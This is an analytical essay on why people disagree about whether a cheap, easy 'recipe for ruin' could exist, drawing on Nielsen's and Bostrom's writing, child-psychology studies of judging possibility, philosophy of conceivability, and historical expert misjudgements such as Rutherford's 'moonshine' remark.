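# Why people disagree about whether a recipe for ruin is possible, and what stories do to that judgement

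## The question and the answers people give

A recipe for ruin is a simple, cheap, easily followed procedure that would end humanity or cause world-changing destruction. Nobody knows of one, and whether one could exist is an open question about nature and technology. People answer it very differently, mostly by instinct. The physicist Michael Nielsen named such recipes and described the disagreement in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023).

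Nielsen imagines an oracle that knows everything, and asks whether it could supply an easy recipe for a device that destroys the whole world. A bright teenager would have to be able to build the device in a month with $10,000, without alarming any security service. Nielsen calls this a doomsday question. He also asks what is the least that such a device would cost. That version is harder to dismiss, because a sceptic must either claim that no sum would be enough or name a figure and defend it.

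Other versions of the question leave out the teenager. Is there an arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons that would destroy the world if somebody made it? Is there a state of a single electron that would? Nielsen once asked on Twitter what would happen if someone fired one electron at the Earth with an energy of 10<sup>60</sup> electron volts. Most of the replies were poor, and the few from people who knew the relevant physics disagreed with one another. At that energy, a good answer may need a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not have. Restricting the question to low energies doesn't help much, because a small seed might set off a process that rearranges existing matter, as ice-nine does to the oceans in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*.

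### Why ask an oracle

Nielsen was writing about artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, but he used the oracle to ask first whether a recipe for ruin exists, separately from whether an AI could find it. If someone claims that a future AI could find a cheap way to kill everybody, the natural reply is that no AI will be so capable. That may well be right, but a recipe could exist even if no AI ever found it. The oracle is assumed to know whether one exists, so the question is only about physical law and human capabilities.

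A recipe's existence is then only the first of several conditions for ruin. On Nielsen's account, a person who expects to be safe can hope that no recipe exists, that machines won't find one if it does, that their safeguards will keep it from users if they find it, or that nobody will have both the wish and the ability to use it if it gets out. So someone can answer yes to the oracle and still expect to be safe. Nielsen grants that the gap between present and complete knowledge is probably enormous and that a recipe might stay safely lost in it, though his own intuition is the opposite.

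### What "possible" means

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "possible". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of a nuclear bomb made from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. This bomb is *conceivable*, because anyone can follow the description and it contains no evident contradiction. But we now know that it is not *physically possible*, because the laws of nature do not allow those parts to produce a nuclear explosion in any arrangement.

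A bomb made with plutonium or enriched uranium was already physically possible in 1900, when nobody had thought of it. It became *feasible*, meaning achievable with stated means, only in the 1940s, and then only for a government willing to pay. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023), a commentary on Bostrom's paper, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, which is two million times the teenager's budget. The laws of physics don't fix this price, though. Nielsen calculates that the energy released by a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as wholesale electricity. A bomb is expensive chiefly because fissile material is hard to produce, and nobody could have known that before the 1930s.

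When two people are asked whether a recipe for ruin is possible, they can give opposite answers without disagreeing, because they may be answering different questions. One may take the question to be whether such a recipe can be ruled out, and say that of course it is possible. The other may take it to be whether a teenager could cause ruin with what is on sale today, and say of course not.

Nielsen's wording of the question changes from one essay to the next, so a careful person could consistently answer no to one version and yes to another. His original question concerned what people could build with today's technology. Two months later, the oracle in his *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023) also understood all possible future science, which greatly widens the range of things that might prove terrible. His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024)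 replaces the bright teenager with an individual or small group of typical education and resources, and asks whether anyone will *ever* discover a recipe they could follow. The damage also varies, from destroying the world in the first version to ending humanity or killing more than 90 per cent of it in his *ASI existential risk* (2025).

Feasibility also depends on surroundings. Nielsen points out that a pathogen could devastate one population and do nothing to another that has immunity, and that missiles are less of a threat if a working shield already exists. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he calls logically possible but implausible.

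Nielsen's second imaginary case is the reverse of Bostrom's glass bomb, which is easy to imagine but cannot work. It involves a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each under a thin inert coat. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But with a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the magnesium would catch, and it burns hot enough to strip more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, so the fire would feed itself and spread across the sands. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry. If it holds, a world-consuming fire on that planet is physically possible and trivially feasible, but the inhabitants would think the idea absurd until they learned the chemistry. How easily people can imagine something is therefore a poor guide to whether it is possible.

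### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

Bostrom's glass bomb is part of a larger argument, in which he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and we cannot put a ball back once it is drawn.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" story shows what discovering a recipe for ruin might be like. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful nuclear energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom changes the physics, so that Szilard realizes a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard must keep this secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he has to tell them why, and then more people know. Perhaps the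 government bans nuclear physics, and the physicists it has put out of work wonder what the secret is until some of them guess. Perhaps it confiscates the ingredients instead, but civilization can't do without metal, and broken glass lies about for decades. Cities are destroyed, some by people who just wanted to see what would happen. Bostrom's optimistic ending has informant networks, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic one, nuclear civil wars go on until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

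None of this is evidence that a black ball exists. What the story does show is how little ordinary government could do about one, and Bostrom builds that into his definition. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis states that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features make up that condition:

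- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop any individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are in play.
- Motives vary as widely as they do among people now. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

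Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. That bar is much lower than extinction. In his account, a more destructive technology can be harder to use and still make the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable, but it would if the same effort let them release something that kills billions. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

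The hypothesis is not the same claim as the existence of a recipe for ruin, although Nielsen sometimes writes as if it were. The hypothesis could be true without such a recipe, because Bostrom also counts other vulnerabilities, such as a military technology that rewards whichever great power strikes first, or a much worse version of global warming to which everyone contributes a little. A recipe that existed but that nobody ever found would not make the hypothesis true, because the hypothesis is about what people will attain.

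Nielsen coined the term Friendly World Hypothesis for the opposite outlook, which he had implicitly held for most of his life. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He chose not to define it as the plain denial of Bostrom's claim because he wanted a position that was interesting in its own right, with a continuum of views between it and Bostrom's. Someone who puts the chance of ever reaching such capabilities at one in three, for instance, holds neither hypothesis. As worded, both hypotheses can also be true at once. If some future technology would by default kill a fifth of humanity, and nothing worse is ever within reach, Bostrom's hypothesis is true because a fifth exceeds his threshold, and Nielsen's is true because civilization survives. Nielsen describes his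 version as a very rough converse and says he isn't sure of the best formulation.

Nielsen (2026) goes further in *Which Future?*, writing that asking whether the hypothesis is true or false is "not the best framing" and that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is. The answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he thinks, bioengineering has put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. He now speaks of the vulnerable world *problem* because people have some choice in the matter. Almost all possible technologies will never be invented, so it matters which ones societies look for and what defences they build along the way. This framing seems better for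 thinking about policy, but the question for the oracle still matters, because how vulnerable the world can become depends partly on what recipes nature allows.

### Three kinds of answer

Nielsen expected people to fall into two camps, depending on whether they immediately felt that recipes for ruin were possible or impossible. Many of the people he talked to could not conceive of such a recipe, while some found it quite easy. He then noticed a third camp of people who really did not want to engage with the question. He says the programmer John Carmack refused to consider it, but he thinks Carmack is too honest for motivated reasoning to be a likely explanation.

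Nielsen thinks the third camp in effect sides with the Friendly World without arguing for it. This is a fair description of the consequences, since existing policy continues if nobody engages, but it may misrepresent what these people believe. Elsewhere he lists reasons for not engaging that imply no view on the answer: the idea is strange, and ignoring wild-sounding scenarios is usually sensible; mass death is unpleasant to think about; and someone who isn't a biologist, chemist or physicist has little means of judging the scenarios. People who decline for that last reason may be the most careful in any of the camps.

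Nielsen thinks many people readily accept that a recipe for ruin is possible because they have heard stories about one. He considers this weak grounds, since a story can be compelling and false. There is also a smaller group of imaginative scientists who take a broad and long view of technology and know how unlikely fire or the fission chain reaction would have seemed before anyone had encountered them. Quite a few of these scientists, though not all, find recipes for ruin plausible, and their opinion worries him more.

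The evidence for all of this comes from conversations. Nielsen wrote his first account as an imaginary interview based on talks with many people, and he gives no counts and no record of how he put the question to each of them. He thanks about thirty people by name for the discussions behind it, many of them scientists and AI researchers, so the account doesn't show how common each answer is among the public. He belongs to the first camp himself, and his view has become firmer. In 2023 he wrote that such technologies "may be discovered", and by the end of 2024 that they probably would be if present institutions continue. He reports that people's answers go together with how much they worry about AI, and he suspects that the intuition shapes the worry. But people who already fear AI, or already find the fear silly, could instead be choosing their answers to match.

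His explanation is also lopsided. He attributes yes answers to stories and wide scientific knowledge, but he says less about the people who answer no, mainly that their professional backgrounds gave them little feel for how much power lies hidden in matter. That may be true of many of them. But a person might also fail to imagine a recipe for ruin because there isn't one, and the two cases would feel the same to that person.

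## How people judge whether something never seen is possible

Nobody has seen a recipe for ruin, so nobody can tell from memory whether one could exist, yet many people answer at once. Psychologists have spent about twenty years studying how people judge whether unfamiliar events could happen, mostly by asking young children about odd pets and unpleasant foods. They have not tested judgements about world-ending technology, and they knew the right answers to their own questions, whereas nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin is possible. But their experiments show what people rely on when they judge something they have never encountered.

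Roughly, a person judging whether an unseen event is possible may try to recall something similar that has happened. They may also try to simulate the event by working out how causes they know could bring it about. If the attempt succeeds, the event seems possible, and if it fails, the event seems impossible. Psychologists disagree about how much recall and simulation each contribute, and nobody has shown that they come in this order. The risky part is concluding from a failed attempt that the event is impossible, since the attempt can fail as easily because the person knows too little as because the laws of nature rule the event out.

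### Children who deny the improbable

In *Improbable or impossible?* (2007), the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether extraordinary events could occur in real life. Children and adults agreed that nobody could walk through a brick wall or turn applesauce back into an apple. They disagreed about things that are merely strange, such as keeping a zebra as a pet, growing a beard down to the toes or drinking onion juice. Adults accepted these about as readily as ordinary events such as washing a car. The 4- to 6-year-olds mostly said they could not happen, and even the 8-year-olds accepted them much less often than adults did. In three further experiments that asked the question in different ways, the youngest children still tended to call improbable events impossible.

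In their review *Denying the possible*, Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) report that other groups have since found the same thing many times, including in China and Iran. Children also deny that unfamiliar machines, such as voice changers and motion detectors, are possible. When Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) asked 4- to 7-year-olds whether anyone had *ever* eaten pickle-flavoured ice cream, they also said no. These findings contradict the popular belief that small children think anything can happen.

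The children do understand that rare things happen. If they see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally agree that a person could pull out the red one without looking. Even toddlers seem to distinguish rare events from impossible ones. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, found this by comparing how well 335 children aged 2 and 3 learned after nearly identical events of the two kinds. Goulding and colleagues suggest that the marble question is easy partly because children can see every possible outcome and don't have to think of any themselves.

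Bostrom's urn of inventions makes a hard question look easy. People disagree about whether the urn contains a black ball, and nobody can look inside. A reader who pictures a black ball among the white ones has already assumed that it does, and only has to accept that somebody could draw it.

### Similar cases and known causes

Shtulman and Carey propose that children judge whether an event is possible by looking for circumstances that would bring it about. A child who hears about onion juice tries to imagine how somebody could come to have some, fails, and says that nobody could drink it. Adults, in their view, assume that an event is possible unless it breaks some physical principle, so an adult who has never thought about juicing an onion still says that somebody could drink the juice.

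These two rules give opposite answers to the doomsday question. Someone who looks for a way to destroy the world on a teenager's budget finds none and concludes that it is impossible. Someone who looks for a law of nature that forbids it also finds none and concludes that it is possible. Nobody has tested whether this difference divides Nielsen's camps, but it would explain how two people who know equally little could both feel sure. Both rules are unreliable here, because the first would have ruled out most inventions shortly before somebody made them, and the second would count as possible anything that a person doesn't know enough physics to exclude.

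Brandon Goulding and Ori Friedman have a rival explanation, in which people mainly ask whether anything similar has happened before. For *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, they told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either an ordinary fact or an improbable one, then asked about a related improbable event. Children were more willing to believe in a pet zebra if they had first heard about a pet elephant, and in a house shaped like a coffee mug if they had heard about one shaped like a shoe.

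Adults seem to do this as well. In a 2023 study, Goulding and Friedman found that adults' judgements of whether an event resembled something that had already happened predicted whether they thought it was possible. Most people agree that somebody could live to 120 but not to 200, though few could explain the biological reason. They probably know of people who lived a little past 100, but of nobody who came near 200.

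One experiment in the review by Goulding and colleagues compared the effects of explaining a mechanism and giving a precedent. Explaining to children how a juicer works, with apple juice as the example, made them no more likely to accept that cauliflower juice was possible. More children accepted it when the example was pickle juice, and adding the explanation to this odd example increased acceptance further. In another study, 6- and 7-year-olds could say how somebody might have got a peacock (from a pet store) but still overwhelmingly denied that anyone could have one, though they may have been explaining how it would happen in a story.

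Precedent may not be the only factor in these judgements. Children who use an experimenter's hint may not look for such hints on their own, and no hint so far has made children accept improbable events as readily as ordinary ones. Young children also say it is impossible to do some things for which they have plenty of precedents, such as breaking a rule they have broken themselves.

If adults rely on precedent, they will be less likely to think a recipe for ruin is possible, since humanity has never ended. Nielsen offers a partial precedent for ice-nine. About 2.4 billion years ago, some cyanobacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis, which gives off oxygen. Oxygen gradually built up in an atmosphere that had held only traces of it, and it very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. Whether this resembles a recipe for ruin depends on which features a person compares. It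 was a small change that spread by itself until it remade the planet, but it was slow and nobody designed it. A listener who has never heard of it, and who thinks of the teenager's device as a school science project, will find no similar case.

People can also reconsider their first intuition. In *The Development of Modal Intuitions*, Goulding, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked whether children come to accept improbable events because they learn to reflect on that intuition or because the intuition itself changes. They found that both children and adults take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or truly impossible ones. Other work suggests that reflection helps. Children who resist the tempting wrong answer to brainteasers such as "What do cows drink?" are better than others their age at recognising that somebody could make garlic-flavoured ice cream but not lava-flavoured ice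 cream.

But people need a reason to reflect. Samuel Ronfard, Goulding and Jonathan Lane proposed in 2025 that a feeling of uncertainty provides it. As noted in the 2026 review, however, a child who knows nothing about the causes involved may feel certain that the event is impossible, and so have no doubt to prompt a second look. An adult who knows little physics could easily be in the same position when hearing the doomsday question.

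### When "could not" means "must not"

Moral judgement also affects what people consider possible. Many young children say that nobody *could* wear pyjamas to school, or lie to a parent about the school being closed. Adults normally know better, but Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that adults were more likely to call immoral events impossible when they had to answer quickly. Haste did not have this effect on their answers about ordinary or merely improbable events.

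Judgements of what is permissible and what is possible also go together when people answer more slowly. The review by Goulding and colleagues describes a study in which Shtulman and Tong (2013) asked adults whether a woman may eat her dog after a car has killed it, and whether people will ever teleport objects. Those who judged more of the odd actions permissible also judged more of the extraordinary achievements possible. This correlation doesn't show that moral views shape beliefs about physics, because some people may be readier than others to say yes to strange things.

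Using a recipe for ruin would be about the worst act anyone could commit, so a quick "no" to the doomsday question may partly be a moral reaction. A stronger claim would be a stretch.

The people in these experiments knew how a person lies or cheats, whereas the doomsday question is whether the means exist at all. The effect on adults also depends on their answering quickly, so it explains a first reaction better than a view somebody has held for years.

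### Whether conceiving is evidence

Children's imagination turns out to follow what they know about causes. Lane, Ronfard and colleagues (2016) asked 6- to 8-year-olds to picture various events and say whether they had managed it. The children struggled to picture a person turning an onion into a banana, and had more success with a person making onion juice. But they often denied that either could happen, though more firmly for the banana. Being able to picture something did not persuade them that it was possible. (With adults, imagining an event tends to make it seem likelier, which is a separate effect.)

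Philosophers have long argued about whether being able to conceive of something is a good reason to believe it is possible. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), endorsed the maxim that nothing we clearly conceive is absolutely impossible. We can conceive of a golden mountain, so one could exist, but we cannot conceive of a mountain without a valley, so we regard that as impossible. By "absolutely impossible" Hume meant something like self-contradictory, which is a much stronger claim than that the laws of nature forbid it. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) he remarked that if we reason without experience, a falling pebble may for all we know put out the sun, which would be a recipe for ruin that almost anyone could follow. Hume argued that only experience teaches us what causes what, so on his view we cannot learn whether nature allows such a recipe just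 by conceiving of it.

Stephen Yablo defended a more careful link in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993). For Yablo, a person conceives of something by imagining a world that they take to make it true. This gives them some evidence that it is possible, though later knowledge can defeat that evidence. He also distinguishes finding something inconceivable from being unable to tell. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It's easy to picture a mathematician announcing a counterexample, but the picture doesn't include a number that fails, so it gives no reason to think the conjecture false. Many people who say they can imagine a recipe for ruin may similarly be picturing the teenager, the garage and the devastation without picturing a device that would work.

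Peter van Inwagen was more sceptical. In *Modal Epistemology* (1998) he accepts that we know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood elsewhere in the room. He compares this ability to judging distances by eye, which works at close range and fails at very long range. Transparent iron is one of his remote cases. To imagine it, someone would have to imagine the iron's structure in the detail that a solid-state physicist works with, and not just picture a clear rod and call it iron. By that standard, a reader of *Cat's Cradle* imagines a frozen sea and a story about how it froze, but not ice-nine itself.

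Van Inwagen's scepticism counts equally against a confident "no", since someone who can't judge remote possibilities can't rule them out by instinct either. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett called the mistake of ruling things out this way "Philosophers' Syndrome", or "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity". He was criticising people who could not imagine how a machine might be conscious and concluded that none could be. The child who says that nobody can drink onion juice makes the same mistake.

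A vivid image can mislead just as badly. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have often drawn a wheel with weights on hinged arms, which swing outwards on one side and fold inwards on the other. The outer weights have more leverage, so it is easy to imagine the wheel turning forever. It is also easy to overlook that more of the weights are on the folded side at any moment, which cancels the extra leverage. Nielsen gives the example of faster-than-light travel in science fiction, which seems plausible on the surface but would cause severe problems in our universe, such as allowing messages to the past.

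Even specialists in these errors can misjudge a case. Goulding and colleagues cite the alchemists as people who mistook the impossible for the possible, because turning lead into gold is "physically impossible". No chemical process can do it, but nuclear physics permits it. In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that lead nuclei passing close to one another in the Large Hadron Collider had turned into gold, in amounts measured in trillionths of a gram. The alchemists were wrong about what was feasible with a furnace.

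### Fire and the magnesium planet

Nielsen shows how absurd a real thing can sound by asking the reader to imagine describing fire to someone who has never seen it. The listener would hear that it consumes whatever is in front of it and leaves blackened char, that it can move very fast, that it gives off the heat that keeps it going, and that it can destroy areas the size of countries. They have nothing similar to recall, and they could simulate fire only if they knew that wood and air together can release a great deal of heat, and that the heat from one piece can set off the next. Without that knowledge, they would find the description ludicrous.

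He adds that if the atmosphere had much more oxygen, firestorms like those in Tokyo and Dresden would be far easier to start, and fire might come close to being a recipe for ruin. He thinks it is mostly chance that fire isn't one, though he notes that people probably wouldn't be here to discuss it if enormous firestorms were common.

This is a good argument against treating absurdity as proof that something is impossible. It is weaker evidence of how often absurd-sounding things turn out to be possible, because Nielsen picked an example that everyone already knows is real. A stranger to our world would find a description of fire as ludicrous as a description of some equally odd substance that doesn't exist. To learn how reliable that reaction is, one would have to count the absurd-sounding things that don't exist as well as those that do.

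The magnesium planet removes the advantage of hindsight, since no reader has seen that either, but Nielsen has checked its chemistry only roughly. The basic reaction is real, and chemistry teachers demonstrate it:

2Mg + CO<sub>2</sub> → 2MgO + C

The magnesium takes the oxygen and leaves soot. By standard textbook values, this releases about 17 megajoules per kilogram of magnesium, roughly what dry wood gives off when it burns in air. That is plenty of heat, but it is unclear whether one burning grain would heat its neighbours enough to get through their oxide coats before the ground and the air carried the heat away, and whether the ash would smother the fire.

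It is also unclear how the planet could have stayed unburnt. Lightning and meteorites would have struck the sands for a very long time, and sunlight splits a little oxygen off carbon dioxide. If those were enough to start the fire, the sands would have burned before anybody lived there. The planet might then be an example of something impossible that seems possible because it is vividly described. Nielsen suggests that somebody do the calculations and then the experiments, which would need care but would pose no large-scale risk on Earth. Whatever the result, ordinary fire already supports his general point that ignorance can make a possible disaster look absurd.

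### Not wanting to imagine it

Some people may fail to imagine a recipe for ruin because they would rather not try. Nielsen lists strangeness as one reason people don't engage. His example of strangeness misleading people is the French aristocrats of the 1780s, who could not conceive that their king would go to the guillotine within a few years. If people judge by precedent, strangeness is more than an excuse, because things without precedent feel strange.

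Another reason Nielsen gives is that mass death is unpleasant to think about. He quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee that he could not think in detail about bombs destroying American targets, and what would happen to the people there, "without getting very upset and not wanting to consider it at all". Taylor was nevertheless convinced that such attacks were possible. Aversion might have a different effect on someone with no settled view. A person who breaks off the thought early will not have found any way for the disaster to happen, and may later remember having found that there was none. That is a guess, and Nielsen offers no measurements either.

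Besides aversion, desire can also influence the judgement, and a scientist can conclude that recipes for ruin are possible because he wants to prove it. Nielsen admits that he feels strongly drawn to *proving* that they exist, because the puzzle is so interesting, and he suspects that many scientists feel the same. He compares this attraction to what the physicist Freeman Dyson called "the glitter of nuclear weapons", and thinks people ought to resist it.

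The German philosopher Günther Anders thought the trouble was that people's imagination is limited, regardless of what they want. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being", 1956) he described a "Promethean gap" between what we can make and what we can imagine or feel. We can picture and grieve over one death but not a hundred thousand, although one bomb can cause that many. In his *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962) he called his contemporaries inverted utopians, because they had the opposite problem to ordinary utopians, who cannot make what they imagine.

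Anders was writing about a weapon that already existed, so his argument doesn't help us decide whether an undiscovered one is possible. But it suggests that accepting the possibility may change very little. Most people in the 1950s knew that hydrogen bombs were real, but he thought they could not take in what the bombs would do. Someone could likewise answer "yes" to the oracle and then behave no differently.

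In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that the idea of human extinction took shape only from the Enlightenment onwards. People had told stories about the end of the world for thousands of years, but in a religious apocalypse the end has a meaning, and something usually follows it, such as a judgement or a new world. Extinction means that the species is gone and the universe carries on without it. Moynihan thinks the old assumption that nature realizes everything it can, and so never loses anything for good, kept people from conceiving of this. Denis Diderot, for instance, accepted that humanity could die out, but expected humans to return after some millions of years.

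If Moynihan is right, generations of intelligent people failed to conceive of something that was possible all along, mainly because they lacked the concepts and the evidence rather than because they were squeamish or had too few frightening stories. Naturalists didn't generally accept that any species had died out until around 1800, although species had been dying out for hundreds of millions of years.

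## What experts' training does to the judgement

If earlier generations could not conceive of extinction because they lacked the concepts and the evidence, scientific training should help, since it supplies both, and Nielsen thinks it does. He thinks people's answers about recipes for ruin depend a good deal on their field, which gives them a sense of what might still be discovered in nature and what defences people could devise.

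Nielsen first makes the argument about artificial superintelligence. Nobody is an expert on it, just as nobody in the eighteenth century was an expert on cars, so people fall back on the expertise they have. Economists ask what it will do to jobs, lawyers ask who will be liable, and physicists wonder whether there are undiscovered reactions or phases of matter, perhaps with explosive consequences. Nielsen thinks people do the same when they consider Bostrom's hypothesis.

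Nielsen says that a physicist, chemist or biologist with some interest in history has seen many cases in which simple rules led to something nobody expected, such as fire or the nuclear chain reaction, and so respects whatever surprises are left. He says that an economist's intuitions will be different, but he doesn't describe them. Perhaps they come from a career spent watching people adapt. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, people use less of it and somebody finds a substitute, so an economist may expect a new danger to prompt a remedy too. Security specialists learn something closer to the physicist's lesson, because they see one overlooked flaw defeat an expensive defence. In 2025 Nielsen listed computer security researchers alongside natural scientists as people likely to have an intuition for how much power is latent in the world.

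He finds that many other people feel immense destruction can't be cheap and easy to cause, because in many areas results are in proportion to effort. Fire is his counterexample, since one person can start a fire at no cost and cause many deaths and perhaps billions of dollars of damage. He cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9 per cent of GDP in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion in losses. So a tiny cause can have a huge effect, but the figures also show that society pays to contain the danger, as the economist would expect.

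An expert may also understand a threat but know little about how to defend against it. Nielsen noticed that specialists in past climates often understood climate change well but seemed uninformed about capturing carbon. Similarly, a physicist might be good at imagining a weapon but poor at judging whether a city could protect itself.

### What "emergent" means

Nielsen calls these surprises "emergent phenomena", in the sense associated with the physicist Philip Anderson. An emergent phenomenon is something many parts do together that no single part does, and that is very hard to foresee from the rules the parts obey. (AI researchers use the word more loosely, for abilities that appear as models grow.) In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws control all matter, living or not, but denied that someone who knows those laws can work out everything in the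 universe from them.

Freezing is a simple example. The forces between atoms don't favour any particular place or direction, yet when a liquid freezes, its atoms line up in a crystal with definite rows and directions. Nobody could find those rows by examining one atom. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and Anderson made it the centre of his argument.

Nielsen uses water to show the extent of the difficulty. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, governs how water molecules behave. Physicists have spent about twenty years studying water from first principles, but as far as Nielsen knows, they still can't derive the equations that describe how water flows from the Schrödinger equation. His other example is public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. It needed no new physics. People already had the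 ideas about computation behind it, but no one had noticed that they made it possible.

If physicists can't derive the flow of water from the laws of physics, they certainly can't list everything matter could do. So "I know the laws of physics and I see no recipe for ruin" is a weak argument, even from a good physicist. But emergence doesn't show how many of the undiscovered phenomena are dangerous. Superfluidity, in which very cold liquid helium flows without friction, astonished physicists but was harmless. Physicists also learn what cannot happen. Nielsen writes that nature is "simultaneously more constrained and more imaginative than we", and a physicist more impressed by the constraints could form the opposite intuition to his.

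### Whether the training causes the intuition

Nielsen's evidence for a link between field and intuition again comes from his own conversations. There seems to be no study comparing how people in different fields answer the doomsday question. The experiments on precedent offer some indirect support, since part of a physics degree is learning about many odd things that really exist.

But people also choose their fields. A teenager who loves the idea that ordinary matter has hidden powers is more likely to study physics than accounting, and might have answered yes to the oracle before the first lecture. The imaginative scientists, the group that worries Nielsen most, present a similar problem. He chose whom to talk to, and someone who takes strange possibilities seriously is more likely to strike him as imaginative.

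People with the same training disagree too, so a person's field can explain at most part of the disagreement. Nielsen reports that biologists are strikingly divided over whether AI will be able to design viruses to order. The few physicists who gave informed answers to his question about the electron disagreed with one another, and surveys of AI researchers find a wide spread of opinion about the risks of AI.

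A researcher could separate the effect of training from that of choice of subject by asking students the doomsday question when they start a degree and again when they finish. If physics students became more likely to say yes over those years and economics students didn't, training would be the likely cause. A gap in the first week would point to choice of subject. Until somebody does this, Nielsen's claim is a plausible impression from a well-placed observer who has a view of his own.

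### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Expertise can also make people more certain that something is impossible. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected embarrassing cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds of error.

In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. The astronomer Simon Newcomb "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke thought this was the more common error, and that it came more from a lack of courage than a lack of intellect.

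In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. In 1859, two years after Comte died, chemists and physicists were identifying elements in the Sun from the lines in its spectrum. Clarke didn't blame Comte for failing to imagine the spectroscope, because he thought nobody could have.

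He put Ernest Rutherford in the same class. Rutherford did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, and he had a reason for the "moonshine" remark of 1933 that annoyed Szilard. A particle fired at a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few particles hit a nucleus that the process used more energy than it released. This was correct for the reactions known in 1933. Clarke says Rutherford did not allow for a reaction that would keep itself going, as a fire does. Physicists discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, a year after Rutherford's death, and started the first chain reaction in Chicago in 1942.

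This case doesn't fit Clarke's definition perfectly. Szilard thought of a chain reaction without knowing about fission, so the facts known in 1933 were enough to imagine one. But he didn't know which element would work, or whether any would. A careful expert in 1933 could have said that no known reaction would yield useful power but that an unknown one might, and Rutherford's mistake was to leave out that possibility.

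Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to President Truman, made a different mistake. He called the atomic bomb project the biggest fool thing the country had ever done, and added, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen points out that Leahy was well informed. He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis and had long experience with the navy's weapons. Physicists had already discovered fission and run a chain reaction, so no vital fact was missing. In Clarke's scheme that makes it a failure of nerve, although Leahy was confident in his view. He based it on his knowledge of chemical explosives, which release energy by rearranging atoms, and that knowledge didn't apply to splitting nuclei.

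Clarke imagines putting the same idea to a physicist in about 1890. Two pieces of metal do nothing while apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal when they are suddenly brought together. The physicist would have laughed, and he could have explained exactly why the idea was nonsense: energy has to come from somewhere, such as a chemical reaction, a battery or a coiled spring, and none of these could supply a millionth of the amount. Someone who knew no physics might have been less certain that it was impossible.

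The physicist in this argument relied on a true law but an incomplete list of possible energy sources. An expert has much stronger grounds for calling something impossible if a law rules out every mechanism, known or unknown, than if no known mechanism would work. Most confident denials of recipes for ruin seem to rest on the weaker grounds. Conservation of energy doesn't rule out a seed like ice-nine, and nobody has pointed to another law that rules out all such seeds, though this doesn't show that a recipe exists.

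### Castle Bravo

Leahy was judging a bomb from outside nuclear physics. But the designers of the bomb tested in Castle Bravo knew their subject as well as anyone alive, and its yield was still two and a half times what they had predicted.

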